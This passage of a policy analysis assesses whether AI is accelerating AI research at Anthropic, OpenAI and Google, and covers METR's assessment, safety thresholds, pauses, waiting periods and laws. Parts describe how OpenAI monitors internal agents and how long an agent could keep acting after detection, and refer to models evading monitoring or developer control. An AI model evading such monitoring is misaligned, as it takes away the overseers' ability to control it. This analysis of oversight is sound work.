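Anthropic's published estimates of the speed-up rose over the autumn. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the company estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its September report on Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in a later report on a Haiku model.

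### METR's assessment of November 2026

Alongside the review, METR published its own assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the project, which ran from 12 August to 29 October with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

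Brinsa reports that METR learned how unreleased models scored and when most Anthropic employees got access to each one. The access dates matter because a model can start helping to develop its successor long before its own public release. METR worked from records and interviews, and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

Most of the team concluded that on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably getting better at about double the pace of the period from March 2024 to October 2025. The individual estimates vary a lot:

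| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 |
| AECI scores, main analysis | 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8 |
| AECI scores, alternative analyses | From 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Scores with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index, such as how many of the tasks are very difficult. That assumption matters because moving from 80% to 90% on a test might take a little progress or a great deal, depending on how hard the remaining questions are. According to Brinsa, most alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 is therefore a better guide than the interval to what can be concluded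 from the benchmarks.

Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case 1.4 may be too low. METR also cautioned that models are nearing the top scores on Anthropic's benchmarks.

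#### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but considered this very uncertain. It thought other factors had probably played a large role when progress first sped up in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause.

Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

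These findings are about people doing research faster with AI's help, and METR did not find that AI was doing the research by itself. Anthropic's replacement test, which would be met if models could do the work of all its research staff, therefore looks unmet, and the dispute is about the doubling test.

#### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

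Anthropic said it made the redactions to protect information that could help other developers go faster. That reason has some force, since publishing methods for speeding up AI research would spread the risk METR was studying. But the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", in METR's words. Brinsa quotes Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and Responsible Scaling Officer, who agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

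One reason to trust that judgement is that METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it used Anthropic's models for free. METR also disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and had a colleague without that conflict review the member's work. But METR depends on Anthropic for future access, and acknowledged that criticising redactions could put that access at risk.

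Access to all the evidence would not have settled the question either. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the full evidence of acceleration is stronger than the public evidence, and suggests that Congress ask for the complete report.

### From doubled progress to a tenfold speed-up of researchers

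Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up individual researchers by much more, perhaps tenfold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the unredacted version.

Her argument has three steps:

1. Computing power for training is growing no faster than before, so algorithms must be improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as they used to. Cotra uses 2 to 3 times, to allow for doubt about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.
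2. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, and only labour has sped up, labour has to increase by the square of that improvement, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. After several months at the higher pace, researchers need still more help to keep it up, so Cotra arrives at about 10 times.

Cotra uses "tenfold speed-up" to mean that researchers do everything ten times as fast, including thinking and reading. This would accomplish far more than having ten times as many people, since a team of ten rarely gets ten times as much done as one person. She doubts that any amount of hiring could have sped up Anthropic's research this much.

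The first two steps fit into one formula. With *k* for how many times faster AI has made overall progress, *s* for the share of earlier progress that came from better algorithms, and *a* for the weight of labour in finding them:

speed-up of researchers = (1 + (*k* − 1)/*s*)¹ᐟᵃ

If *k* is 2, and *s* and *a* are both one half, the answer is 3², or 9. Changing one number at a time gives very different results:

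| Assumption | Speed-up of researchers |
|---|---|
| *k* = 2, *s* = ½, *a* = ½ | 9 times |
| AI caused only 80% of the doubling (*k* = 1.8) | About 7 times |
| AI raised the overall pace only 1.4-fold (*k* = 1.4) | About 3 times |
| Algorithms provided two thirds of earlier progress (*s* = ⅔) | About 6 times |
| Labour has a weight of two thirds (*a* = ⅔) | About 5 times |
| Labour has a weight of one third (*a* = ⅓) | 27 times |

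#### Whether algorithms and computing power are separate

Cotra's first step assumes that the contributions of algorithms and computing power are independent and can be multiplied. This fails if some new methods only work in very large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers it possible that much algorithmic progress is of this kind. Part of the researchers' apparent contribution would then depend on larger training runs, and there would be no clean way to measure how much faster the researchers had become.

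The step also assumes that when AECI scores rise twice as fast, the combined effect of algorithms and computing power is growing twice as fast. A training method that happens to suit benchmarks could raise scores faster without improving the models as much. In that case, *k* would be less than 2, and the researchers would need a much smaller speed-up.

#### Whether labour and experiments matter equally

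Cotra calls her assumption of equal weights a very simple model, and nobody has measured the true weights. The table shows how much the required speedup depends on them. If experiments matter twice as much as labour, researchers would have to be 27 times as fast, which is hard to believe if they still do part of the work themselves.

On the strongest bottleneck views, experiments limit progress so strictly that no amount of extra labour helps. Davidson thinks the doubled pace rules these views out, though not a bottleneck that starts to matter later. But if hiring or a new training method, rather than AI, caused most of the acceleration, these views could still be right.

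The second step also assumes that computing power for experiments kept growing at its usual rate. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but a company can move chips from other work to experiments. If Anthropic had twice as much computing power for experiments as the old trend implied, the required speed-up would fall from 9 to 4.5.

METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety research, but the company dropped that check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. The result might have helped determine whether the threshold for automated AI research had been reached.

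#### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

Some invented numbers illustrate the third step. Suppose that after a normal year of algorithmic progress, the next advance takes 1.5 times as much labour, and ordinary hiring exactly makes up the difference. If algorithms then improve three times as fast for four months, the company uses up a year's worth of easy discoveries but has had only four months to hire. AI then has to provide about 1.3 times as much help as at the start to keep up that pace, so a sevenfold speed-up would have to become a ninefold one.

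The direction of this adjustment is plausible, but its size is a guess. If ideas are not getting harder to find, no adjustment is needed and Cotra's estimate stays at 4 to 9 times. If they are getting harder to find very quickly, she has underestimated the speed-up.

#### Comparing the result with other evidence

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra notes that this is close to her result. Brinsa contrasts the staff's figure with METR's estimate that the speed of progress has only doubled, but the two figures are consistent on Cotra's assumptions.

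The match is still weak support, because staff answered the polls with emoji reactions and METR treated the results as very loose evidence. The values in the table also range from 3 to 27, so other assumptions could have matched very different poll results.

Amdahl's law is a reason to think that a tenfold speedup is too high an estimate, because it would require that the work researchers still do at normal speed took up no more than a tenth of their time before AI. People at Anthropic still choose research directions, interpret results and talk to one another, which probably accounts for more than a tenth. AI could partly offset this by helping them choose better experiments, which would raise their output without saving time.

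A severalfold speed-up seems more likely than a tenfold one. If so, either labour matters more than Cotra assumes, or AI caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

Accounts differ on whether Anthropic says it has reached the threshold. On 6 November, Cotra quoted Anthropic as writing that week, in the registration document for its share offering, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Zinner, however, quotes a November filing in which Anthropic declared the threshold met. Companies usually amend these documents several times before selling shares, so the two may have quoted different versions.

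"May imminently meet" is an odd phrase for this threshold, because Anthropic crosses it by expecting progress to double. If the company had expected a doubling soon, it would already have crossed the threshold. The phrase makes sense only if Anthropic thought a doubling was possible but not yet likely enough to count as expected. According to Zinner, Anthropic did come to expect one, which meets the threshold under its own policy.

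That would settle the formal question, but not whether progress at Anthropic has actually doubled because of AI.

#### The case that it has

Cotra concludes from METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company has already crossed the threshold. METR's best estimate is that progress has about doubled, that AI is probably the main cause, and that computing power for training is not growing faster. The policy requires only that automation be a plausible cause, and METR's estimate of 80%, though uncertain, is more than enough to meet that requirement.

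Anthropic's private August estimate supports the same conclusion. It was already just below two, and the company's researchers have since had better models to work with. METR had also seen the redacted evidence, and most of its team settled on a doubling, although the figure for all developers' models was only 1.4.

Mowshowitz adds that the scores of newer, unreleased models strengthen the case because they make a lasting change in Anthropic's pace more plausible. From the public models alone, someone could argue that Anthropic made one large jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace.

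The threshold also requires that further acceleration seem likely. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent it over the next year. The public can't check this finding because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

Experts have recently been more likely to underestimate the pace than to overestimate it. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and the result surprised many people. Mowshowitz also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's figures on how much research Claude leads. On that trend, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might be close to automating all of it by the end of that year. This extrapolation assumes that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the work AI has already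 taken over, which is doubtful.

Davidson is more cautious. He now expects AI research to become fully automated sooner than he had thought, but is only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating. Much of his doubt is about computing power for experiments. He expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast even without that acceleration.

Companies can also decide to slow down. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that on 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to improve its models more slowly. METR was still collecting its data at the time.

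#### The case that it has not

The doubling is far from certain. The main benchmark estimate is slightly below two, and some alternatives are well below it. All these estimates come from well-specified tasks, while Anthropic's threshold refers to aggregate AI capabilities. If models are improving more slowly at open-ended work, the overall acceleration is smaller than these estimates.

METR also used a different baseline from the one in Anthropic's policy, which compares the current pace with the fastest that Anthropic sustained without much help from AI. METR's baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025 and includes a relatively slow period for the company. A faster baseline would make the speed-up smaller. But AI was already helping somewhat by 2025, and removing its contribution would make the baseline slower.

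The hardest condition to meet is that progress be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Suppose progress has exactly doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase. The other 20% would have raised the pace to 1.2 times the old rate even without AI, so progress is only about 1.7 times (2/1.2) as fast as it would be without AI.

If AI's share is 80%, overall progress would have to reach about 2.7 times the old rate to meet this condition. The calculation assumes progress without AI would not have slowed, for example because of a lack of new ideas. If it would have slowed, Anthropic is closer to the threshold.

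The cause of the acceleration is also in dispute. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, that Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did. In this kind of training, models learn by trial and error to work through problems step by step. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. The public data show a similar change in Anthropic's scores in late 2025.

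Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's acceleration. If agents explain Anthropic's acceleration, OpenAI would probably have sped up a second time, because its researchers have agents too. But Nostalgebraist sees only one acceleration at each company.

Reasoning training is a good alternative explanation for the change in late 2025, and METR agrees that factors other than AI probably mattered then. It is less convincing for October 2026, because METR judged the current cause separately, using evidence the public can't see. If reasoning training caused the change, Anthropic's scores should continue along a straight line at the new slope, whereas the line should get steeper if AI is increasingly doing the research.

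There are faint signs that the trend in METR's chart is getting steeper. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew the chart with several trend lines. One jumped when Mythos arrived and then rose 1.63 times as steeply as before. Another allowed ten weeks for researchers to benefit from Mythos, and its slope increased to 1.69 times the old one.

Dprkay, a commenter, suspects that the pace was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and has only recently approached 2, but adds that the error bars are large and the whole pattern could be noise. Two of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's assessment mentioned hiring as a cause. Anthropic redacted a third researcher's favoured interpretation, revealing only that it was a "non-AI factor".

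The evidence makes it likely that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks has sped up a lot, and that AI is now the largest cause. It doesn't establish that Anthropic has observed everything its doubling test requires, mainly because the test requires a comparison with progress without AI. An expected doubling is easier to defend, since the estimates have been rising and the company's researchers keep getting better models. If Anthropic declared the threshold met on that basis, the decision was reasonable.

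### OpenAI

*OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) summarises unusually detailed data that OpenAI published in September on its own use of AI. By mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. Several internal teams had stopped holding office hours to help researchers with technical problems, because agents now handled much of that work.

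Staff used agents unevenly. The median researcher spent more than $600 a day on computing for agents, while one at the 90th percentile spent more than $7,000. Dprkay estimates from OpenAI's chart that spending at the 90th percentile doubled in about five weeks. Spending can't keep doubling that fast for long, because it would soon become hard to justify.

OpenAI's High threshold requires AI to help as much as giving every researcher a good mid-career engineer as an assistant. With 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, OpenAI has more than enough agent labour to do this. It is less clear whether the agents' work is good enough, because OpenAI's "research intern" does well-defined tasks under human direction, and a good mid-career engineer can do more than that. Researchers who seldom use agents may also get less help than a full-time assistant would give them. OpenAI therefore seems to be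 close to its High threshold, and may already be past it.

Nothing public suggests that OpenAI is near its Critical threshold, which requires progress at five times the pace of 2024 for several months. In OpenAI's public scores, nostalgebraist sees a single acceleration, of about twofold, though these scores can't show how fast its unreleased models are improving. OpenAI's figures on agents and experiments are also weak evidence of how fast its research is progressing, because a company could triple its experiments and learn little more if the extra ones are less promising.

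OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), posted on 18 November, has a broader set of measures: how researchers spend their time, how much code they change, how agent use compares with the cost of human labour, and OpenAI's own version of the ECI. That index is the most relevant to the Critical threshold because it tracks how good the models are, while the other measures mostly track how much work goes into making them.

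OpenAI also acknowledged in September that it did not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. This concerns safety rather than speed, but it matters for the threshold because OpenAI has a 2028 goal for an automated AI researcher.

### Google DeepMind

Google appears to have published much less about its own position. The internal figure that Naam used concerns the length of tasks Google's models can complete, so it doesn't show whether Google is developing better models faster.

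Google has probably met the first part of its acceleration level, since every leading developer has probably used a model to speed up AI development by now. Showing that progress has also sped up substantially would require the kind of data that Anthropic gave METR, and no outside group appears to have published a similar assessment of Google. METR's estimate of 1.4 covers models from all developers, so it doesn't isolate Google's pace.

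## What developers must do once a threshold is reached

According to Zinner, Anthropic declared in November that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Under the company's policy, outsiders may get to check more of its work, but it has to slow down only in some circumstances, such as when it is clearly ahead of every competitor.

### What Anthropic must do and what it only hopes to do

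Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists the company's own plans for each threshold next to what it thinks every frontier developer should do. At the AI research threshold, Anthropic plans to:

- run ambitious research projects on protecting its models from the world's best-resourced attackers
- keep logs of all critical AI development, and use AI to search them for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by staff or models
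- examine Claude's behaviour systematically, including its internal workings
- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined
- publish the results in its Risk Reports, with at least one outside reviewer

The technical items on this list come from Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals are "not hard commitments", even though the policy introduces the list with "We will". Anthropic promises to grade its progress publicly and to try not to lower a goal just because it can't reach it. Missing a goal wouldn't delay a model, though it would embarrass the company.

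Anthropic's recommendations to the industry are much more demanding. Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state would not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. The developer should also show that malicious insiders, including the chief executive, couldn't use the model to cause one, and that the model is unlikely to cause one by itself. Anthropic thinks this would require roughly Security Level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, which means protection against theft by states. It has not committed to reaching that level on its own.

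Anthropic's firm duties are mostly about disclosure. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and the report must cover any internal model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from automated research than any model it has analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

The November declaration matters most because it could require outside review of Anthropic's next Risk Report. Anthropic would then have to show at least one reviewer a nearly unredacted version. The reviewer can't have a financial interest in Anthropic and is free to publish criticism, but has no power to stop a model.

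### What OpenAI and Google require

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets fewer but firmer requirements at this threshold. At High, OpenAI must protect the model's files with security controls that meet its High standard. At Critical, it must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls adequate for a Critical model. This is the clearest stopping rule in the three frameworks, but it applies only once progress reaches five times its 2024 pace or OpenAI has a superhuman research agent.

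In September 2025, Flynn and colleagues announced that Google would review a safety case before releasing a model with advanced AI research abilities and before any large-scale internal use of it. Reviewing internal use makes sense because a model can speed up research without being released. For security, Google's February 2025 framework recommended RAND's level 3 for models that accelerate AI research and level 4 for models that automate it. But Google presented such measures as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption might depend on what others did.

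| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger security | Goal, with level 4 as a recommendation to the industry | Duty at High, and a halt at Critical until OpenAI has specified stronger controls | Recommendation to the industry |
| Monitoring of internal use | Goal | One of the safeguards against misalignment that OpenAI can rely on | Google decides case by case |
| Written safety argument | A Risk Report is a duty, but a strong argument for safety is a recommendation | Planned report on safeguards against misalignment | Duty |
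| Outside review | Duty if the Risk Report leaves out important information | Optional | Optional |

Companies set all of these duties for themselves and can change them, as Anthropic did with the most important one in February 2026.

### Why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

Anthropic used to describe its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 of the policy removed this language. As GovAI points out, the old wording implied that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't make a model safe enough, and the new policy has no general rule that it would.

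Anthropic's main argument is that public safety depends on all developers together. If one company pauses while others continue with weak safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace. The company that paused also falls behind and is less able to do useful safety research or influence others. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July statement by employees of frontier companies, describes the same competitive pressure.

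Anthropic's argument that pausing could make the world less safe fails if rivals would behave the same either way. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic's models create a 1% risk of catastrophe and a rival's create 3%, for a total of about 4%. A pause removes Anthropic's 1%, so it makes the world less safe only if it raises the rival's risk above 4%. That could happen if the rival gains customers and money and no longer has a careful competitor to live up to. Anthropic therefore has to show that its absence would make others substantially more dangerous, but it asserts this in its policy without giving much evidence.

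When it announced the change, Anthropic also said it had expected thresholds to produce agreement about when AI had become dangerous, but its tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed one. It added that one company might be unable to put in place some of the safeguards it had envisaged for later models. RAND considers its highest security level "currently not possible" and thinks reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

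GovAI adds that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare a threshold met, because doing so could lead to a pause. This is a strong argument, and it fits what happened in November, when Anthropic declared its AI research threshold met once doing so no longer threatened to stop its work. But a threshold also protects people less if declaring it met has few consequences for the developer.

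#### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Many people had understood Anthropic's commitment to pause as binding. GovAI reports complaints that the company had made the commitment look firmer than it was and had failed to correct that impression.

The old policy contained an escape clause in a footnote. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version was much broader and let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic therefore kept to the policy's written terms, but few people had probably taken the footnote into account in their plans. Other companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and GovAI worries that they will now weaken their own commitments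 without adding anything in return.

Researchers at GovAI disliked the change at first but later became more positive. They thought Anthropic had been unlikely to pause anyway, and that admitting this was better than leaving in place a promise it wouldn't keep. They also valued the Risk Reports, which explain why Anthropic goes ahead with a model even when it thinks the risk is high.

Admitting that a commitment is weak is better than pretending otherwise, but the admission doesn't serve the commitment's purpose. Governments would have taken an unexpected pause as a sign that a leading developer was seriously worried. They can much more easily ignore a report in which the developer finds a high risk and then justifies going ahead. Anthropic could also have kept more firm duties that don't depend on competitors. GovAI suggests minimum spending on its safety goals, or board approval for models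 above a certain level of capability. The damage to trust also gives people less reason to believe the promises in the new policy.

### What happens when a rival is less careful

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has, or will imminently have, a model over the AI research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. The second is when every competitor at this level can make such an argument. Anthropic must then at least match their overall protection, and delay until it does.

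Neither promise applies if a careless rival is close behind, which is probably the most likely case. In April, Anthropic clarified that it might still pause in other circumstances, but this leaves the decision to the company. If Anthropic goes ahead mainly because its competitors are just as dangerous, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report.

OpenAI's safeguards apply by default whatever other developers do, but its Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust them if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and publicly acknowledge that it is making the change. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

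In theory, this rule is better. If every developer followed it, none could be the first to lower its standards, because each would have to point to a rival that already had. But a single developer without such a rule could start a gradual decline in standards. The rule is also hard to apply to automated AI research. A company can test a rival's released product, but it can't easily find out how closely the rival monitors the agents working in its research department.

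### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

OpenAI paused training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, partly because of its threshold for cyberattacks rather than one for autonomous AI research. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time the company had paused parts of its development over safety.

OpenAI gave three reasons for slowing down: the Hugging Face break-in, preliminary evidence that Astra might have Critical cyber capability, and rapid progress in its internal research. It did not announce that a model had reached its AI self-improvement threshold, but most of the new safeguards would also be useful at that threshold because they concern what models do inside the company.

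OpenAI used to focus its monitoring on the internal uses it considered riskiest. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations, and whenever Astra uses tools for any work. Detectors check the model's internal activity for warning signs and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators.

OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of finding concerning activity. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, and staff can't show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the work. An agent could keep going for an hour after OpenAI finds the activity, which is a long time for software that works much faster than people. That is still much shorter than the Hugging Face attack, which lasted several days.

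OpenAI also moved risky work to more isolated computers, starting with safety research. In mid-August, it had not yet moved a significant number of Astra workloads. OpenAI's response is the best evidence so far that a framework can affect a developer's plans. But it took a break-in at another company, as well as reaching a threshold, to prompt that response, and OpenAI continued smaller-scale training throughout.

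### Anthropic's six-week delay and 14-day wait

Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. On 30 November, he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that no particular incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety progress was unsatisfactory by January.

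Anthropic delayed pretraining its next frontier Claude model to January so that it could improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to alignment and related projects. Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

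The other measure deals directly with automated AI research. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei described this as an experiment and a first small step. He would like the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend.

#### How much time these measures buy

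Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, used a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate the effects of the six-week delay. The median estimate was that dangerous capabilities would arrive only two to three days later, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so the January run can use any better methods Anthropic has found by then.

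A waiting period delays research only slightly, for a similar reason. Suppose a new model makes research 25% faster than the previous one. During a 14-day wait, staff using the old model do work that would have taken about 11 days with the new one, so they lose about three days. But they lose time again with every new generation, so a permanent rule slows research more than a single delay does.

| Measure | Estimate | Median delay |
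|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Lifland, dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Lifland, full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Lifland, automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Lifland, full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Lifland, automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months |

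Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, got similar results for superintelligence: a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. They also used the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement with Lifland is not independent confirmation. They point out that Amodei had hoped pacing would add a year or two, and the delay from his proposed wait falls well short of that.

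Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was much harsher and found the 14-day offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He compared Anthropic to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who needs to stop, not just slow down slightly. Lifland also wants a pause, followed by negotiations with China on a slowdown lasting many years. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build the most advanced AI first.

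Neither measure slows AI down much, as critics say, but they may have other benefits. Six weeks of extra security work may help a good deal if someone would otherwise have stolen the model, and Lifland thinks the short wait is useful practice for a longer one. The greater weakness is that both measures are voluntary and neither is in the Responsible Scaling Policy, so Anthropic can end them without changing its framework.

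### A shared limit on capability

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that developers would agree on these limits and would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability. A shared limit would address Anthropic's reason for dropping its pause, because a developer that stopped at the limit would not fall behind others that also stopped there.

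Any such limit needs a measure that developers can compare. Pachocki proposed perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text after pretraining. For each piece of a text, the model gives a probability *p* to the piece that actually comes next. Then:

loss = average of −ln *p*

perplexity = e raised to the power of the loss

A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among eight equally likely options, so lower is better. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought perplexity was a good candidate for one measure among several. He also quotes a METR employee who preferred it to measuring computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

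Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own figures in reply in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to work on shared measures. He thinks loss is an excellent research tool but sees three problems with using it as a limit.

The first problem is that a limit on loss does not capture what a model learns from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技, gives the examples from Anthropic's reply. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

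Kaplan also thinks developers could easily game the measure by changing their training in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the finished model. And if the limit covered only pretraining, developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

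These objections are convincing against a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki wanted to combine loss with other measurements. Kaplan would add the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last is the most relevant to recursive self-improvement, but METR and Anthropic found it hard to measure. Developers would still be making individual promises, and neither company has found a way to make a rival keep one.

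### What the law adds

Laws can bind every developer at once, but the current ones mostly require companies to disclose what they do.

| Law or code | When it applies | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a risk framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Publish a risk framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
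| Illinois, SB 315 | From the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year |
| EU code of practice | For companies that sign it | Publish a summary of a risk framework, report on each model to regulators, and in many cases use outside evaluators |

The details for New York come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) is the source for the Illinois audits and describes them as the first such requirement in any state. Annual audits could do a lot to address the problem of companies evaluating themselves, but a new generation of models may arrive every few months, so several could come out between audits.

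SB 53 expressly covers internal deployment. Large developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and must regularly send the state summaries of those risks. But the law does not list automated AI research as a catastrophic risk, so a dramatic speed-up in AI research would matter only if it created a risk of one of the harms in the law's definition, such as a model evading its developer's control. The New York and Illinois laws broadly follow California's approach, so they probably have the same gap.

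The EU code lists the ability to automate AI research and development among the capabilities that developers should consider, and treats AI systems that create or improve other AI systems as a possible source of loss of control. It sets no threshold for this ability, so companies choose their own. The code also calls on developers to describe how they use a model in developing other models. However, the underlying EU law covers models that companies put on the European market, and it is less clear how far it applies to a model that a developer uses only internally.

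OpenAI responded to these laws with its Frontier Governance Framework, which mainly covers released models. The framework classifies self-improvement as a loss-of-control risk. OpenAI may consult outside experts but doesn't promise to.

The most useful part of SB 53 is probably the requirement that developers follow their own published frameworks, because it makes voluntary promises legally binding. But OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote separate documents to comply with the law. OpenAI's promise to halt development at Critical is in its Preparedness Framework, while in its governance framework it promises only not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high. California would therefore probably find it hard to enforce the halt. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is also very small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

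In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues for a federal law that would go much further. Under the main provisions, which Lifland quotes, companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as an employee. The government could block internal training as well as releases if the risk to the public was unacceptable. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports Amodei's view that states should remain free to set stricter rules in most areas.

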